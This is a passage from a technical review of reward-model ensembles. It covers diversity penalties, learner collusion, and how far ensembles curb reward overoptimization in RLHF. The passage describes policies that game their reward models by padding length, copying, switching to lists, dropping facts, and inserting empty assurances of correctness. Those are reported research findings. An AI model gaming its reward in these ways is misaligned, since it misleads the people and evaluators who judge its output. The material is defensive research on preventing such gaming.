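Suppose the target is 0 and two members predict 1 and -0.5. Their squared errors are 1 and 0.25, so the average error is 0.625. The mean prediction is 0.25, and each prediction lies 0.75 away from it, so the ambiguity is 0.5625. Subtracting the ambiguity from the average error gives 0.0625, which is the squared error of the mean prediction.

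Ambiguity is the variance of the members' predictions, which Coste and colleagues use as their measure of disagreement. It can be computed for any input, labelled or not. Krogh and Vedelsby used it to choose which input to label next, picking the one with the largest ambiguity out of 800 random inputs, and this made their networks learn faster.

The decomposition is an identity, though, and does not imply that more ambiguity means less error. If the two predictions each move 10 further out, to 11 and -10.5, the ambiguity rises to 115.5625 and the average error to 115.625, but the error of the mean is still 0.0625. Extra ambiguity helps only when the members' average error grows by less than the ambiguity does. In one of their experiments, Krogh and Vedelsby raised the ambiguity of five networks by withholding a different 40 of the 200 training examples from each, but the ensemble's error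 was no lower than with nothing withheld.

A related formula shows which errors a diversity term can reach. Brown, Wyatt and Tiňo (2005), in *Managing Diversity in Regression Ensembles*, start from an earlier decomposition of the mean's expected error over repeated training runs:

$$\text{bias}^2 + \frac{1}{M}\,\text{variance} + \Big(1 - \frac{1}{M}\Big)\,\text{covariance},$$

where each quantity is an average over members or pairs of members. For five members with a variance of 1, the last two terms add up to 1 if the members always err together, 0.6 if their covariance is 0.5, and 0.2 if they err independently. A diversity term aims at the covariance. The bias term is a shared error, and no amount of cancelling between members removes it.

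### Negative correlation learning

In negative correlation learning, the method of Liu and Yao (1999), in *Ensemble learning via negative correlation*, member $i$ has the loss

$$e_i = \tfrac{1}{2}(f_i - t)^2 + \kappa\,(f_i - \bar f)\sum_{j \neq i}(f_j - \bar f),$$

where $\kappa$ sets the strength of the penalty. The deviations of the other members sum to $-(f_i - \bar f)$, so the penalty is just $-\kappa (f_i - \bar f)^2$, and a member lowers its loss by moving away from the mean. The original derivation holds the mean fixed while differentiating, which gives

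$$\frac{\partial e_i}{\partial f_i} = (f_i - t) - \kappa\,(f_i - \bar f).$$

Brown and colleagues point out that the mean is not fixed, because it contains $f_i$, so the exact derivative has an extra factor of $2(1 - 1/M)$ in front of the second term. This factor only changes the scale of $\kappa$, so they keep the method and give it a better justification. Minimizing the average error minus $\kappa$ times the ambiguity gives the same gradient, up to a constant.

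At $\kappa = 0$ the members train independently. At $\kappa = 1$ the two $f_i$ terms cancel and the gradient for every member is $\bar f - t$, which is $M$ times the gradient of the mean's squared error. Full-strength negative correlation learning therefore trains the average as if it were one large network, and a member's error matters only through its effect on the average.

In the example with predictions of 1 and -0.5, independent training gives gradients of 1 and -0.5, so both predictions move towards the target of 0. At $\kappa = 1$ both gradients are 0.25, so both predictions move down, including the one that was already too low.

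Subtracting the average gradient from a member's gradient leaves $(1 - \kappa)(f_i - \bar f)$, which pulls that member towards the mean. The pull weakens as $\kappa$ rises and vanishes at $\kappa = 1$, where the loss no longer limits how far apart the members can be. Above 1, the term pushes members away from the mean, and the push grows with their distance from it, whereas kernel repulsion weakens as members separate.

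### From squared error to preferences

Preference data supply a winner instead of a target value. The loss on one comparison is $\ell(z) = \log(1 + e^{-z})$, where the margin $z$ is the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's. Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, extend the decomposition to any twice differentiable loss by defining diversity as the members' average loss minus the loss of their mean. For the preference loss this becomes

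$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_i \ell(z_i) - \ell(\bar z) = \frac{1}{2M}\sum_i \sigma(z_i^*)\big(1 - \sigma(z_i^*)\big)(z_i - \bar z)^2,$$

with each $z_i^*$ somewhere between $z_i$ and $\bar z$. It is a variance again, but with a weight on each term that never exceeds 1/4 and shrinks towards zero for large margins. Two members with margins of 2 and -1 have a diversity of 0.246. With margins of 6 and 3, which are just as far apart, the figure is 0.014. The diversity term therefore mostly encourages disagreement about comparisons that the ensemble finds difficult.

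Repulsion at full strength still amounts to training the members jointly on the loss of their average margin, $\ell(\bar z)$. The derivative of this loss is $-\sigma(-\bar z)/M$ with respect to every member's margin.

Adding the squared penalty to the preference loss would be a mistake. A badly wrong member has a loss roughly proportional to its margin, while the penalty's magnitude grows with the square of the spread. Two members with margins $T$ and $-T$ have an average loss of about $T/2$ and a squared spread of $T^2$, so for any positive $\kappa$ the total falls without limit as $T$ grows. If diversity is instead defined through the loss itself, this happens only above full strength, where Jeffares and colleagues prove that the objective has no lower bound.

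### Gains in deep regression

The main evidence that negative correlation helps modern networks comes from computer vision. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Regression via Deep Negative Correlation Learning*, applied it to four tasks: counting people in crowds, rating personality from video, estimating age from photographs and sharpening low-resolution images. The gains over a conventional ensemble were largest in crowd counting. The figures are mean absolute errors, in people per image.

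| Test set | Conventional ensemble | Negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| UCF_CC_50 | 380.5 | 288.4 |
| Shanghaitech, part A | 91.6 | 73.5 |
| Shanghaitech, part B | 21.3 | 18.7 |
| WorldExpo'10 | 16.4 | 9.1 |

The other gains were smaller. On personality ratings the coefficient of determination rose from 0.470 to 0.497, and on fourfold image enlargement the signal-to-noise ratio rose from 24.7 to 25.6 decibels. On ages, the share of estimates within five years of the truth went from 83.1% to 83.8%. (The paper gives the average age error as 2.85 years in one table and 2.35 in another, against 2.89 for the conventional ensemble.)

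The members in these experiments are output heads on one shared network, not separate networks, and each head reads its own slice of the top layer's features. More heads helped up to a point. On part A of Shanghaitech, the error fell from 105.4 with one head to 73.5 with 64, then rose to 179.4 with 128, when each head had few features to use. The diversity term was also very weak. Zhang and colleagues found that strengths of 0.001 to 0.01 usually worked well, in a notation where full strength is about 0.5.

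They also tried the same squared penalty with two losses that, like the preference loss, penalize large errors less heavily than squared error does. Both variants beat the conventional ensemble at crowd counting, but one did worse at estimating ages (an average error of 2.94 years), and both were less accurate at predicting personality. So the clearest gains depend on squared error, which reward models trained on comparisons do not use.

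### Learner collusion

Jeffares and colleagues found that independent training beat joint training on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, even though joint training directly optimizes the ensemble's average, which is what developers will use. They trained ensembles of three to ten networks with eight architectures, and the independently trained version was more accurate every time, by between 4.2 and 13.6 percentage points. Five ResNet-18 networks, for example, reached 68.1% accuracy when trained independently and 62.7% when trained jointly.

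Their explanation is learner collusion. Suppose all members compute nearly the same function $f$, and member $i$ outputs $f + c_i$, where the shifts $c_i$ sum to zero. The average is still $f$, but the measured diversity can be arbitrarily large. This happened above when two predictions moved to 11 and -10.5. At full strength, the shifts do not increase the training loss, and they give the members no independent view of the data.

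Jeffares and colleagues tested for collusion by training ensembles of small networks on four tabular regression problems, raising the strength of the diversity term from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. If members collude, diversity should be disproportionately large relative to the ensemble's error. Diversity stayed low at most strengths but rose sharply near 1, often to well above the squared error of the mean prediction. Under collusion, subtracting each member's constant offset should also remove much of the diversity, and at full strength it typically removed about half. Colluding members should also depend on each other, because removing one leaves another's shift unbalanced. Dropping 20 to 60% of the members at random raised the error sharply near full strength, but hardly at all at lower strengths.

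Collusion does not always hurt performance. It barely changed the test error on a data set of Facebook posts, perhaps because a single feature carried almost all the information. The damage also occurs mostly when training is almost fully joint. A small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 had its lowest test loss at an intermediate degree of joint training, and Jeffares and colleagues suggest that partial joint training may be worth pursuing. Leaving out random ensemble members at each training step reduced the collusion but weakened the individual networks enough to cancel the benefit.

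Cordero-Encinar and colleagues later trained their coupled language-model adapters in this intermediate range, at $\alpha = 0.8$. The resulting specialization looks more like real diversity than a set of constant shifts, but the team did not run the collusion checks.

Constant shifts are a bigger problem for reward models than for the regression networks. In regression, an offset raises a member's own error, so any diversity strength below 1 discourages it. A reward model can add five points to every score without changing any margin, so the preference loss stays the same. Constant shifts can therefore satisfy a diversity term computed on raw scores, whatever its strength. For kernel repulsion with the bandwidth of 0.1 from the earlier example, a constant gap of one point on two responses reduces the kernel to $e^{-20}$, which nearly eliminates the repulsion even though the members still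 rank every response the same way.

Such offsets would also distort a disagreement penalty. Suppose two members give response A scores of 2 and 1, and response B scores of 1 and 2. Both responses have a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. If we add 3 to all of the first member's scores and subtract 3 from all of the second's, the means stay the same, but the variance rises to 12.25 for A and 6.25 for B. The penalty then favours B for a reason unrelated to quality. Subtracting each member's average score for the prompt removes constant offsets, but not shifts that vary between responses, which Jeffares and colleagues also consider possible.

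### When diversity harms large classifiers

Collusion is a defect of one training objective, but Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) argue more broadly, in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, that large classifiers have little to gain from diversity of any kind. They trained 574 ensembles of three or four networks on four image data sets, using four diversity terms, one of them the same interpolation towards joint training. Each term could encourage or discourage diversity. The table counts the ensembles whose accuracy was more than two standard errors below that of a plain ensemble, within two standard errors of it, or more than two above it.

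| Networks | Diversity | Worse | Similar | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Encouraged | 12 | 7 | 66 |
| Small | Discouraged | 46 | 33 | 3 |
| Large | Encouraged | 82 | 38 | 14 |
| Large | Discouraged | 40 | 78 | 37 |

The classical advice to encourage diversity holds for small networks but reverses for large ones, where following it did harm in 61% of cases. On ImageNet, a plain ensemble of three ResNet-18 networks had an accuracy of 71.5%. Encouraging diversity lowered this to 71.1% at half strength and 70.2% at nine tenths of full strength.

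Abe and colleagues attribute the reversal to confident, correct predictions. When every member gives the right class a probability of 0.99, members can differ noticeably only if some become less sure, which lowers the average. Large networks make many such predictions, while small ones make more mistakes that other members can correct. Most of the test images on which the extra diversity produced a large spread were ones that a plain ensemble already classified correctly.

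If this explanation is right, the harm should disappear when outputs have no upper limit, since one member's overestimate can then offset another's underestimate. Abe and colleagues tested this by training large networks with squared error on the same kind of images. Encouraging diversity improved 12 of the 16 ensembles. Softening the training labels, which makes classifiers less confident, also reduced the harm but did not reverse it.

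Reward ensembles fall between these cases. Their members learn from a classification loss, but the ensemble averages unbounded scores, and Abe and colleagues say that their mechanism need not apply to such averages. Reward models also have fewer confident and correct predictions to spoil, because annotators often disagree. These differences weaken the second objection more than the first, because Jeffares and colleagues found that joint training also did badly when they averaged raw scores.

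Abe and colleagues also studied diversity that doesn't make individual members less accurate, by combining independently trained networks of different architectures. Among more than 1,000 ensembles, those with mixed architectures did slightly better than those with a single architecture and the same average quality. But the best ensembles consisted of the strongest networks, which made nearly identical predictions. On this evidence, a developer who cared only about accuracy might choose five better reward models over five diverse ones.

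### What a disagreement penalty needs instead

Both studies judge an ensemble mainly by its averaged prediction, whereas a disagreement penalty against overoptimization uses the spread of its members' predictions. An ensemble with a slightly worse average could still be harder to exploit if its members disagreed more about overrated responses. D'Angelo and Fortuin's CIFAR-10 result has this pattern, with slightly lower accuracy but better detection by disagreement. Neither critical study tested D'Angelo and Fortuin's method. Jeffares and colleagues class it with methods that keep each member's individual loss, and Abe and colleagues leave it out of their comparison.

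This reply is only partly convincing. Abe and colleagues also measured how well the predicted probabilities matched the outcomes, using log likelihood, the Brier score and calibration error, and found the same pattern as for accuracy. Disagreement between members lowers the confidence of their averaged prediction, so these measures should have improved if the added spread had fallen mainly on mistakes. The pattern also held on CIFAR10.1, a newer test set with somewhat different images. But these measures still assess only the averaged prediction, and a new set of similar photographs is a much easier test than a policy that searches for errors.

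The finding that extra spread falls on correctly classified images is more troubling because it concerns the spread directly. In a reward ensemble, the equivalent would be a penalty on good responses. The finding is not decisive, because a diversity term may raise the spread everywhere and still leave it highest on the errors, and then a smaller penalty coefficient would compensate. Abe and colleagues compared images with equal amounts of spread and did not report whether spread had become better or worse at ranking errors above correct predictions.

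Collusion is a harder objection to answer. Krogh and Vedelsby observed that high ambiguity always means a high average error among the members, but a penalty helps only if the ensemble's mean is wrong too. In the example with predictions of 11 and -10.5, the members are badly wrong but their mean is nearly right, so a penalty would reject a response that the ensemble had scored fairly accurately. Large disagreement is a useful warning only if it arises because the members learned different patterns from the data.

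The best support for the reply is in Abe and colleagues' own survey of earlier methods. Most methods that encouraged diversity on the training set raised accuracy by less than two percentage points or not at all. All five methods that used additional data improved on plain ensembles in some respect. One of them, by Tifrea and colleagues (2022), was better at detecting novel inputs, the task closest to flagging unfamiliar responses. A diversity term can't push ensemble members away from known correct answers on inputs that have no labels, and function-space repulsion can also act on such inputs.

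## The case for plain ensembles and separately pretrained members

Several experiments found that plain ensembles reduce overoptimization considerably, which is an argument against adding a diversity term. Some also suggest that the most useful differences between reward models arise during the pretraining of the underlying language models. If so, pushing members apart during fine-tuning may have little useful effect.

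### Ensembles that differ only by seed

The most favourable results come from Coste and colleagues, who in 2023 repeated Gao and colleagues' gold and proxy design with open models. Their policy had 1.4 billion parameters, their proxy reward models 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion, and their gold reward model 7 billion. The gold model labelled 46,000 comparisons, and they trained ensembles of five reward models on these, both with the labels intact and with a quarter of them flipped. They compared the mean, the minimum (which they call worst-case optimization) and the variance penalty (uncertainty-weighted optimization) with the average result of the five members used individually.

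The experiments used best-of-n sampling with $n$ up to 12,500. With 44-million-parameter reward models, all three rules raised the final gold score over single models by about 30% when the labels were clean and about 75% when they were noisy. The minimum and the variance penalty showed no overoptimization at any $n$, but the mean overoptimized when the labels were noisy.

Reinforcement learning was a harder test, run for 3,000 steps with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard algorithm for this purpose. Without a KL penalty, taking the ensemble's minimum reward or penalizing its variance reduced overoptimization but did not prevent it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated the remaining overoptimization, with no notable loss of gold score. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, and the policy then improved much less. With the 0.01 coefficient, the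 ensembles' gold scores stayed stable even when training ran for 10,000 steps.

In these runs, disagreement between seeds was a useful warning sign. With noisy labels, a policy trained on the mean score drifted towards responses on which the members disagreed, and the variance of the members' scores grew about 2.5-fold during training. With the variance penalty, it grew by only about 20%. The penalty also improved the results of reinforcement learning. With 1.3-billion-parameter reward models and noisy labels, responses from a policy trained on the penalized score beat those from policies trained on single reward models 63.1% of the time, compared with 56.2% for a policy trained on the mean. For best-of-n, the penalty raised the win rate only slightly, from 72.3% to 73.8%.

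Differences between seeds help explain why plain ensembles work. Of the five 44-million-parameter reward models, the one with the highest validation loss did not overoptimize, while others with lower losses did. Changing only the seed can therefore change how easily a policy exploits a reward model, and a developer cannot tell from validation data which model to trust.

All these gains are in the gold model's scores. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, a policy trained on a single reward model kept repeating that the airport was a major hub. The policy trained with the variance penalty avoided the repetition but placed the airport about 70 miles east of the city, when it is a short drive south. A seven-billion-parameter gold model may well fail to penalize an error like that.

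### Weak warnings from a shared starting point

A year earlier, Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, had found disagreement much less informative. They built ensembles from small versions of Gopher, a DeepMind language model, with 117 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The data were people's choices between two summaries of the same Reddit post. Each member started with a new random scoring layer, and training adjusted all its weights using a random half of these comparisons.

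Like Krogh and Vedelsby, they first used disagreement to choose which examples to label. The algorithm repeatedly drew 16 comparisons and selected the one with the largest variance for labeling, until it had 4,096 labels. The resulting reward models were no more accurate than models trained on randomly chosen comparisons.

To find out why, Gleave and Irving trained one reward model on all the human data and treated its predicted probabilities as the truth. They drew new labels from those probabilities and trained ensembles on them, so they knew the exact error of every prediction. The rank correlation between an ensemble's variance and its error was 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42. Even with 42 members, disagreement explained only about 13% of the variation in error.

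Gleave and Irving suspected that the shared pretrained network was to blame. Fine-tuning needs few comparisons because each model stays close to its starting point, but this also keeps members with the same starting point close to one another. They proposed pretraining several smaller models instead, but did not test the idea.

Disagreement between reward models might still restrain a policy even if it correlates only weakly with error on ordinary summaries. That correlation includes both overestimates and underestimates, whereas a penalty needs to work only on the responses that a policy finds by searching for high scores. Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, also suspected that summarization is a less favourable task than the more open-ended questions in their data. They trained one 1.3-billion-parameter network with three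 linear scoring heads and used the lowest score. Under PPO, this reached about the same gold score as the minimum of three complete reward models and avoided much of the decline that occurred with a single model.

This result lets people build ensembles with less compute, but it also supports Gleave and Irving's suspicion. If three heads on one network do as well as three separately fine-tuned networks, then fine-tuning whole copies of one checkpoint adds little useful diversity.

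The more recent *RewardUQ* compared four ways of estimating uncertainty on Qwen3 models, two of them ensembles, and found that model size and initialization mattered most and that no method was best in every case. Small scoring heads on a frozen network performed much better when that network had already been trained as a reward model, on about 26 million preference pairs. This shows the value of a good shared starting point, not of several different ones. The comparison also used benchmark pairs and trained no policy, so it cannot show which ensemble would best resist exploitation.

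### Pretraining seeds against fine-tuning seeds

Eisenstein and colleagues tested this suspicion in 2023. They pretrained T5, a Google language model, from scratch five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The runs differed only in the random seed, which set the initial weights and, because no run got through the whole corpus, also determined which text each run used. They then fine-tuned each network with five more seeds for each task, producing the 25 reward models per task and size.

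The researchers then built two kinds of five-member ensemble, one whose members shared a pretraining run but differed in fine-tuning seed, and one whose members each came from a different pretraining run. They used three tasks: TL;DR, which involves summarizing Reddit posts; Helpfulness, a set of conversations with an assistant; and XSum/NLI, which rewards news summaries for being consistent with the article.

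Their data allow a fairly direct estimate of how much error ensemble members share. When a reward model picks the best of 64 summaries, it favours those it overrates, so its scores for its own choices are too high. At the largest model size on TL;DR, models gave their own choices an average score of 2.88. Models from the same pretraining run but with a different fine-tuning seed gave those choices 2.63, and models from other pretraining runs gave them 2.35. Scoring with a different fine-tuning seed therefore revealed a little under half of the overestimate that scoring with separately pretrained models revealed, and less than 30% of it at the two smaller sizes. The true overestimate may be larger, because all the models learned from the same preference data and could share further errors.

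The separately pretrained ensembles also chose better responses. The table shows how often a larger T5 model, with 11 billion parameters, scored the selected response above one from the initial policy. The ensembles selected responses by the mean of their members' scores.

| Task | Size of each reward model | Single model | Different fine-tuning seeds | Different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
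| TL;DR, best of 64 | 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| | 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| | 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Helpfulness, best of 32 | 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| | 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| | 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

Ensembles of separately pretrained models beat those that varied only the fine-tuning seed in every row. On TL;DR, separate pretraining accounted for more than half of the ensemble's advantage over a single model. On Helpfulness, varying the fine-tuning seed accounted for the larger part, so the claim that diversity must come from pretraining is too strong for that task. Model size mattered more than either source of diversity. On TL;DR, five separately pretrained models of 770 million parameters did about as well as one model of 3 billion.

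Most of the benefit seems to have come from averaging out errors, and little from using disagreement as a warning. Subtracting one standard deviation from the mean lowered the win rate in nine of the twelve ensembles, and always changed it by less than two percentage points. These best-of-n results therefore support diversity for the reason Krogh and Vedelsby gave, but provide less evidence about whether more diversity would improve a disagreement penalty.

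Reinforcement learning pushed the policy much further. The next table gives the larger T5 model's average reward for policies trained with a weak KL penalty (a coefficient of 0.01 on TL;DR and 0.025 on Helpfulness), again using the mean.

| Task | Size of each reward model | Single model | Different fine-tuning seeds | Different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 220 million | -1.78 | -1.31 | -0.82 |
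| | 770 million | 1.43 | 1.56 | 2.04 |
| | 3 billion | 1.73 | 2.36 | 2.37 |
| Helpfulness | 220 million | -0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |
| | 770 million | 1.51 | 2.20 | 2.29 |
| | 3 billion | 2.32 | 2.48 | 2.55 |

With the smallest reward models, even separately pretrained ensembles failed to prevent overoptimization. On TL;DR, reducing the KL coefficient from 0.03 to 0.01 lowered the policy's reward from -0.34 to -0.82. With larger models, the ensembles resisted overoptimization, and the gap between the two kinds narrowed. At 3 billion parameters on TL;DR they were nearly equal, although separately pretrained members still led by about 0.2 when the ensemble used the median instead of the mean.

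Comparing runs at the same KL coefficient slightly understates the case for separate pretraining, because equal coefficients can produce different KL divergences. Eisenstein and colleagues had another language model judge the policies trained with the largest reward models. The policies trained with separately pretrained ensembles did as well as the others or better, and they stayed closer to the initial policy.

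Agreement between models shows a similar trend with size. Two 220-million-parameter models from the same pretraining run picked the same summary out of 64 in 59% of cases, and two 3-billion-parameter models did so in only 43%. The figures for models from different runs were 30% and 26%. Fine-tuning seeds thus produced more variety as the models grew, although D'Angelo and Fortuin expected larger networks to depend less on their random starting points. Three sizes are too few to extrapolate to today's much larger reward models, but these results give no reason to assume that the advantage of separate pretraining keeps growing.

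### Exploits that every ensemble rewarded

Neither kind of ensemble stopped the policy from learning crude tricks. Eisenstein and colleagues examined the outputs of policies trained with 770-million-parameter reward models and found five that survived even in separately pretrained ensembles:

- On Helpfulness, about half of the answers became lists. In the preference data, about 8% of answers had this format, whether annotators had preferred or rejected them.
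- On TL;DR, summaries doubled in length. Preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than rejected ones.
- The same summaries copied more. Their longest overlap with the original post also doubled, again from a slight preference in the data.
- On XSum/NLI, summaries became much shorter.
- They also dropped numbers, leaving out specific facts that a reader might want.

The researchers' explanation is that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses, but underestimate it far from the training data. There, all the members can extend the same trend, such as a slight preference for longer summaries, so their scores agree despite the uncertainty.

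A diversity term could help more with some of these exploits than with others. For length and copying, the data support a mild trend within a limited range, which every member has to fit. The data don't determine how the trend continues outside that range, so repulsion applied to very long summaries might make some members' rewards level off while others keep rising. Lists are a more promising target because they were equally common among preferred and rejected answers, so the data did not directly train the members to favour them. Only three of the five members drove the policy to about 50% lists when used alone, which suggests that the other two rewarded lists less. The ensemble in this analysis used the mean, but a minimum or a disagreement penalty might have made use of that difference.

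Omitting numbers is a different problem, because a short summary without them contains less that can contradict the article. The reward models may therefore be right to call it consistent. The fault is in rewarding only consistency. Even if ensemble members differed widely in other respects, they would still favour vague summaries if they judged consistency correctly. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles brought only small gains on this task, with little difference between ensembles that varied the pretraining seed and those that varied only the fine-tuning seed.

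### Why the two studies reached different conclusions

Coste and colleagues concluded that ensembles can practically eliminate overoptimization, while Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles only mitigate it. Part of this difference is emphasis. In both studies, ensembles did better than single models, but a policy could still exploit an ensemble when it was only weakly constrained to stay near its starting point. However, three choices also made Coste and colleagues' test easier.

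One difference is the source of the labels. Their gold model produced the labels, and they added mistakes by flipping some at random, so the mistakes followed no pattern that a policy could exploit. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences on TL;DR and Helpfulness. Human preferences can contain regularities, such as the slight preference for longer summaries, and every ensemble member learns these from the same data.

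The two studies also measured the effect of KL divergence differently. Coste and colleagues followed one training run and recorded the reward at each divergence it passed through. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy at each of several KL coefficients, for 20,000 steps on these two tasks, until it had roughly converged. A policy passing through a given divergence early in training may not yet have found the highest-scoring responses available at that divergence, so its reward model may look safer than it is. Coste and colleagues' longer runs make it unlikely that this explains the whole difference in results.

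The last choice is the evaluator. In Coste and colleagues' design, the gold model defines quality, so a weakness it shares with the proxies cannot show up as overoptimization. Eisenstein and colleagues could observe the effect of shared weaknesses because they used a second evaluator. The first was a larger T5 model trained on the same preference data as the ensemble members, and the second was PaLM 2, a Google language model that was prompted to compare responses and had not been trained on that data. PaLM 2's judgements showed more reward hacking, with win rates that fell as the policy moved further from its starting point. By those judgements, ensembles still beat single models, and ensembles of separately pretrained members did best in best-of-n on TL;DR.

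A synthetic gold model can make an ensemble look more robust than human preferences would. If a repelled ensemble wins only under Coste and colleagues' conditions, that would not show that it can handle the exploits that survived in the harder setting.

### Members from different model families

Few developers can afford to pretrain a language model five times. Open models from different companies are a cheaper source of variety, and they differ in architecture, training text and much else besides the random seed. Two studies from 2026 give evidence on how much these differences help.

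In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had reward models score every word or word fragment in their vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Across ten leading reward models, those built on Meta's Llama tended to favour words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", while those built on Google's Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". The same difference appeared in the word probabilities of Llama and Gemma themselves, before any reward training.

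To rule out other causes, the team trained Llama and Gemma reward models on identical preference data with identical settings. The gap between them was widest at the start and narrowed early in training. With about 77,000 comparisons from one source, it levelled off about a third of the way through without closing. With about 100,000 comparisons from another source, it largely disappeared. But reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen, which leaned towards relationships even more strongly than Gemma's, still differed from both after that many comparisons.

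This supports the view that pretraining fixes differences which reward training does not easily erase, but it is weaker evidence that those differences are useful. Members that disagree about freedom and love differ in their values, and a penalty on that disagreement would steer the policy towards answers that both score well, even if neither had overrated anything. Qwen and Gemma models also lean the same way, so models from different companies do not necessarily have different biases. One-word answers also reveal little about how reward models judge a long, padded response.

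Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a policy against several families at once. The policy, a four-billion-parameter Qwen model, solved grade-school math problems, and its reward was the probability that an evaluator would answer "Yes" when asked whether the solution was correct. With a single evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, then collapsed much later in training while the reward kept rising. The policy had learned to fill its solutions with empty assurances, such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

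The researchers then averaged the judgements of four evaluators: the policy and frozen models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward curve became smoother, but accuracy collapsed in the same way. The policy again found templates that most evaluators endorsed. Accuracy held up much better when the researchers showed a single evaluator the true answers to just 1% of the problems.

The failure is more telling because they averaged the logarithms of the probabilities, a cautious method that gives a lot of weight to a very low probability from any one evaluator. If three evaluators put the probability of "Yes" at 0.99 and the fourth puts it at 0.01, the result corresponds to a probability of only 0.31. The reward kept rising, which suggests that no evaluator gave "Yes" a very low probability for long.

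Still, these evaluators were general language models answering a prompt, and none had been trained on preferences. Such models may share a tendency to agree with whatever a text asserts, which reward training could weaken. One of the four was also the policy itself, which changed during training. The experiment shows that evaluators with different origins can share a weakness, but it does not establish how often trained reward models from different families would fail together.

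### What this implies for repulsion during fine-tuning

If pretraining determines the differences that matter, function-space repulsion during fine-tuning is at a disadvantage. Members that share a pretrained network begin with the same features, and brief fine-tuning mostly changes how much weight each feature gets. Repulsion could make the members weigh those features differently, but it would have more trouble creating a feature the network lacks, such as one that separates a thorough summary from a padded one.

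An experiment could test this view. If it is right, then on TL;DR at the largest size, five repelled members from one pretraining run should improve only slightly on the 87.3% that fine-tuning seeds achieved, and should stay below the 90% that separately pretrained members achieved. They should still reward long summaries and lists, since even separately pretrained members did. Repulsion may also reduce accuracy, which separate pretraining does not seem to do.

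Supporters of repulsion can reply that Eisenstein and colleagues varied only the seeds, a weak source of variation, and that nothing in the training objective rewarded members for differing. Repulsion might push members much further apart than they ended up in these experiments while still fitting the preferences. The agreement figures lend this some support, since they indicate that one pretrained network can support many different ways of scoring. At the largest size, two models from the same pretraining run chose different summaries out of 64 in 57% of cases, even without repulsion.

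Some recent evidence indirectly supports the same conclusion. Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, copied parts of one fine-tuned network into eight "experts", one always active and the others switched on for particular pieces of text. They trained these on preferences and merged them into a single reward model by averaging their weights. The experts started out identical, so any differences between them arose during reward training. Under PPO with a 1.1-billion-parameter reward model, the versions that used four or six of the switchable experts at a time generally achieved higher gold scores than four-seed ensembles, whether those ensembles used the mean, the minimum or a variance penalty.

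This result is stronger evidence against seed ensembles than for repulsion. No term pushed the experts' outputs apart during training, and the merged model gives a single score, so there is no disagreement to penalize. Its advantage may come from averaging weights or from the extra capacity during training. Its gold scores also fell after their peak, though less than those of an ordinary reward model. The reward models were also weak. On one set of helpfulness comparisons, the best merged model was right 57.6% of the time and the seed ensembles about 55%.

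The reply must also address the trade-off that Gleave and Irving described. A reward model can learn from a modest number of comparisons because it stays close to a pretrained language model. Repulsion strong enough to imitate separate pretraining might push members so far from that model that they can no longer learn well from so few comparisons, and their disagreement would then reflect poor learning. Moderate repulsion might avoid this problem, but no experiment has yet shown whether a useful range exists for reward models, or where it lies.

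Eisenstein and colleagues released all 15 of their pretrained networks, so other researchers could run the missing comparison. They could fine-tune five members from one network with function-space repulsion, then compare them with five plain members from one network and five from separate networks. If repulsion closed most of the 2.7-percentage-point gap on TL;DR, the problem would have been that different seeds alone produced too little diversity. If repulsion raised disagreement but left the gap open, the shared network would be the more likely cause. Adding repulsion to the separately pretrained members would show whether the two methods work better together. Counting lists and measuring summary length would show whether either method reduces the exploits that have persisted so far.

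## The case that disagreement misses shared errors

Even the ensembles whose members were pretrained separately still rewarded lists and overlong summaries. A sceptic would expect this no matter how the members were made to differ. Averaging already removes much of the error that members do not share, so the error left for a policy to exploit is mostly shared, and disagreement does not measure shared error.

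### Shared and individual error

Afrin and Shihab make this objection precise for an ensemble of $J$ members. Fix a prompt and put all the scores on a common scale. Member $j$'s score for response $y$ is then

$$r_j(y) = q(y) + b_j + c(y) + u_j(y),$$

where $q$ is the true quality, $b_j$ is an offset that is the same for every response, $c$ is the error that all members share and $u_j$ is the member's individual error. The offsets cannot change which response has the highest mean score, so they drop out here. In the simplest version of the model, the shared and individual errors are independent of one another and average zero over the candidate responses. The error of the mean score is $c$ plus the average of the $u_j$, which gives

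$$\text{error variance} = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \text{expected disagreement} = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u).$$

Computing the variance of the scores involves subtracting their mean, which cancels $c$, so the second formula has no $\mathrm{Var}(c)$ term. Adding ensemble members shrinks the individual term in the first formula towards zero but does not change the shared term.

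The table shows this calculation for five members. The first row is a plain ensemble whose shared and individual errors each have a variance of 0.5. Each of the other rows changes one thing.

| Ensemble of five | Var(c) | Var(u) | Error variance of the mean | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Larger individual errors, still independent | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
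| Larger individual errors that cancel exactly | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Larger shared error | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 0.4 |
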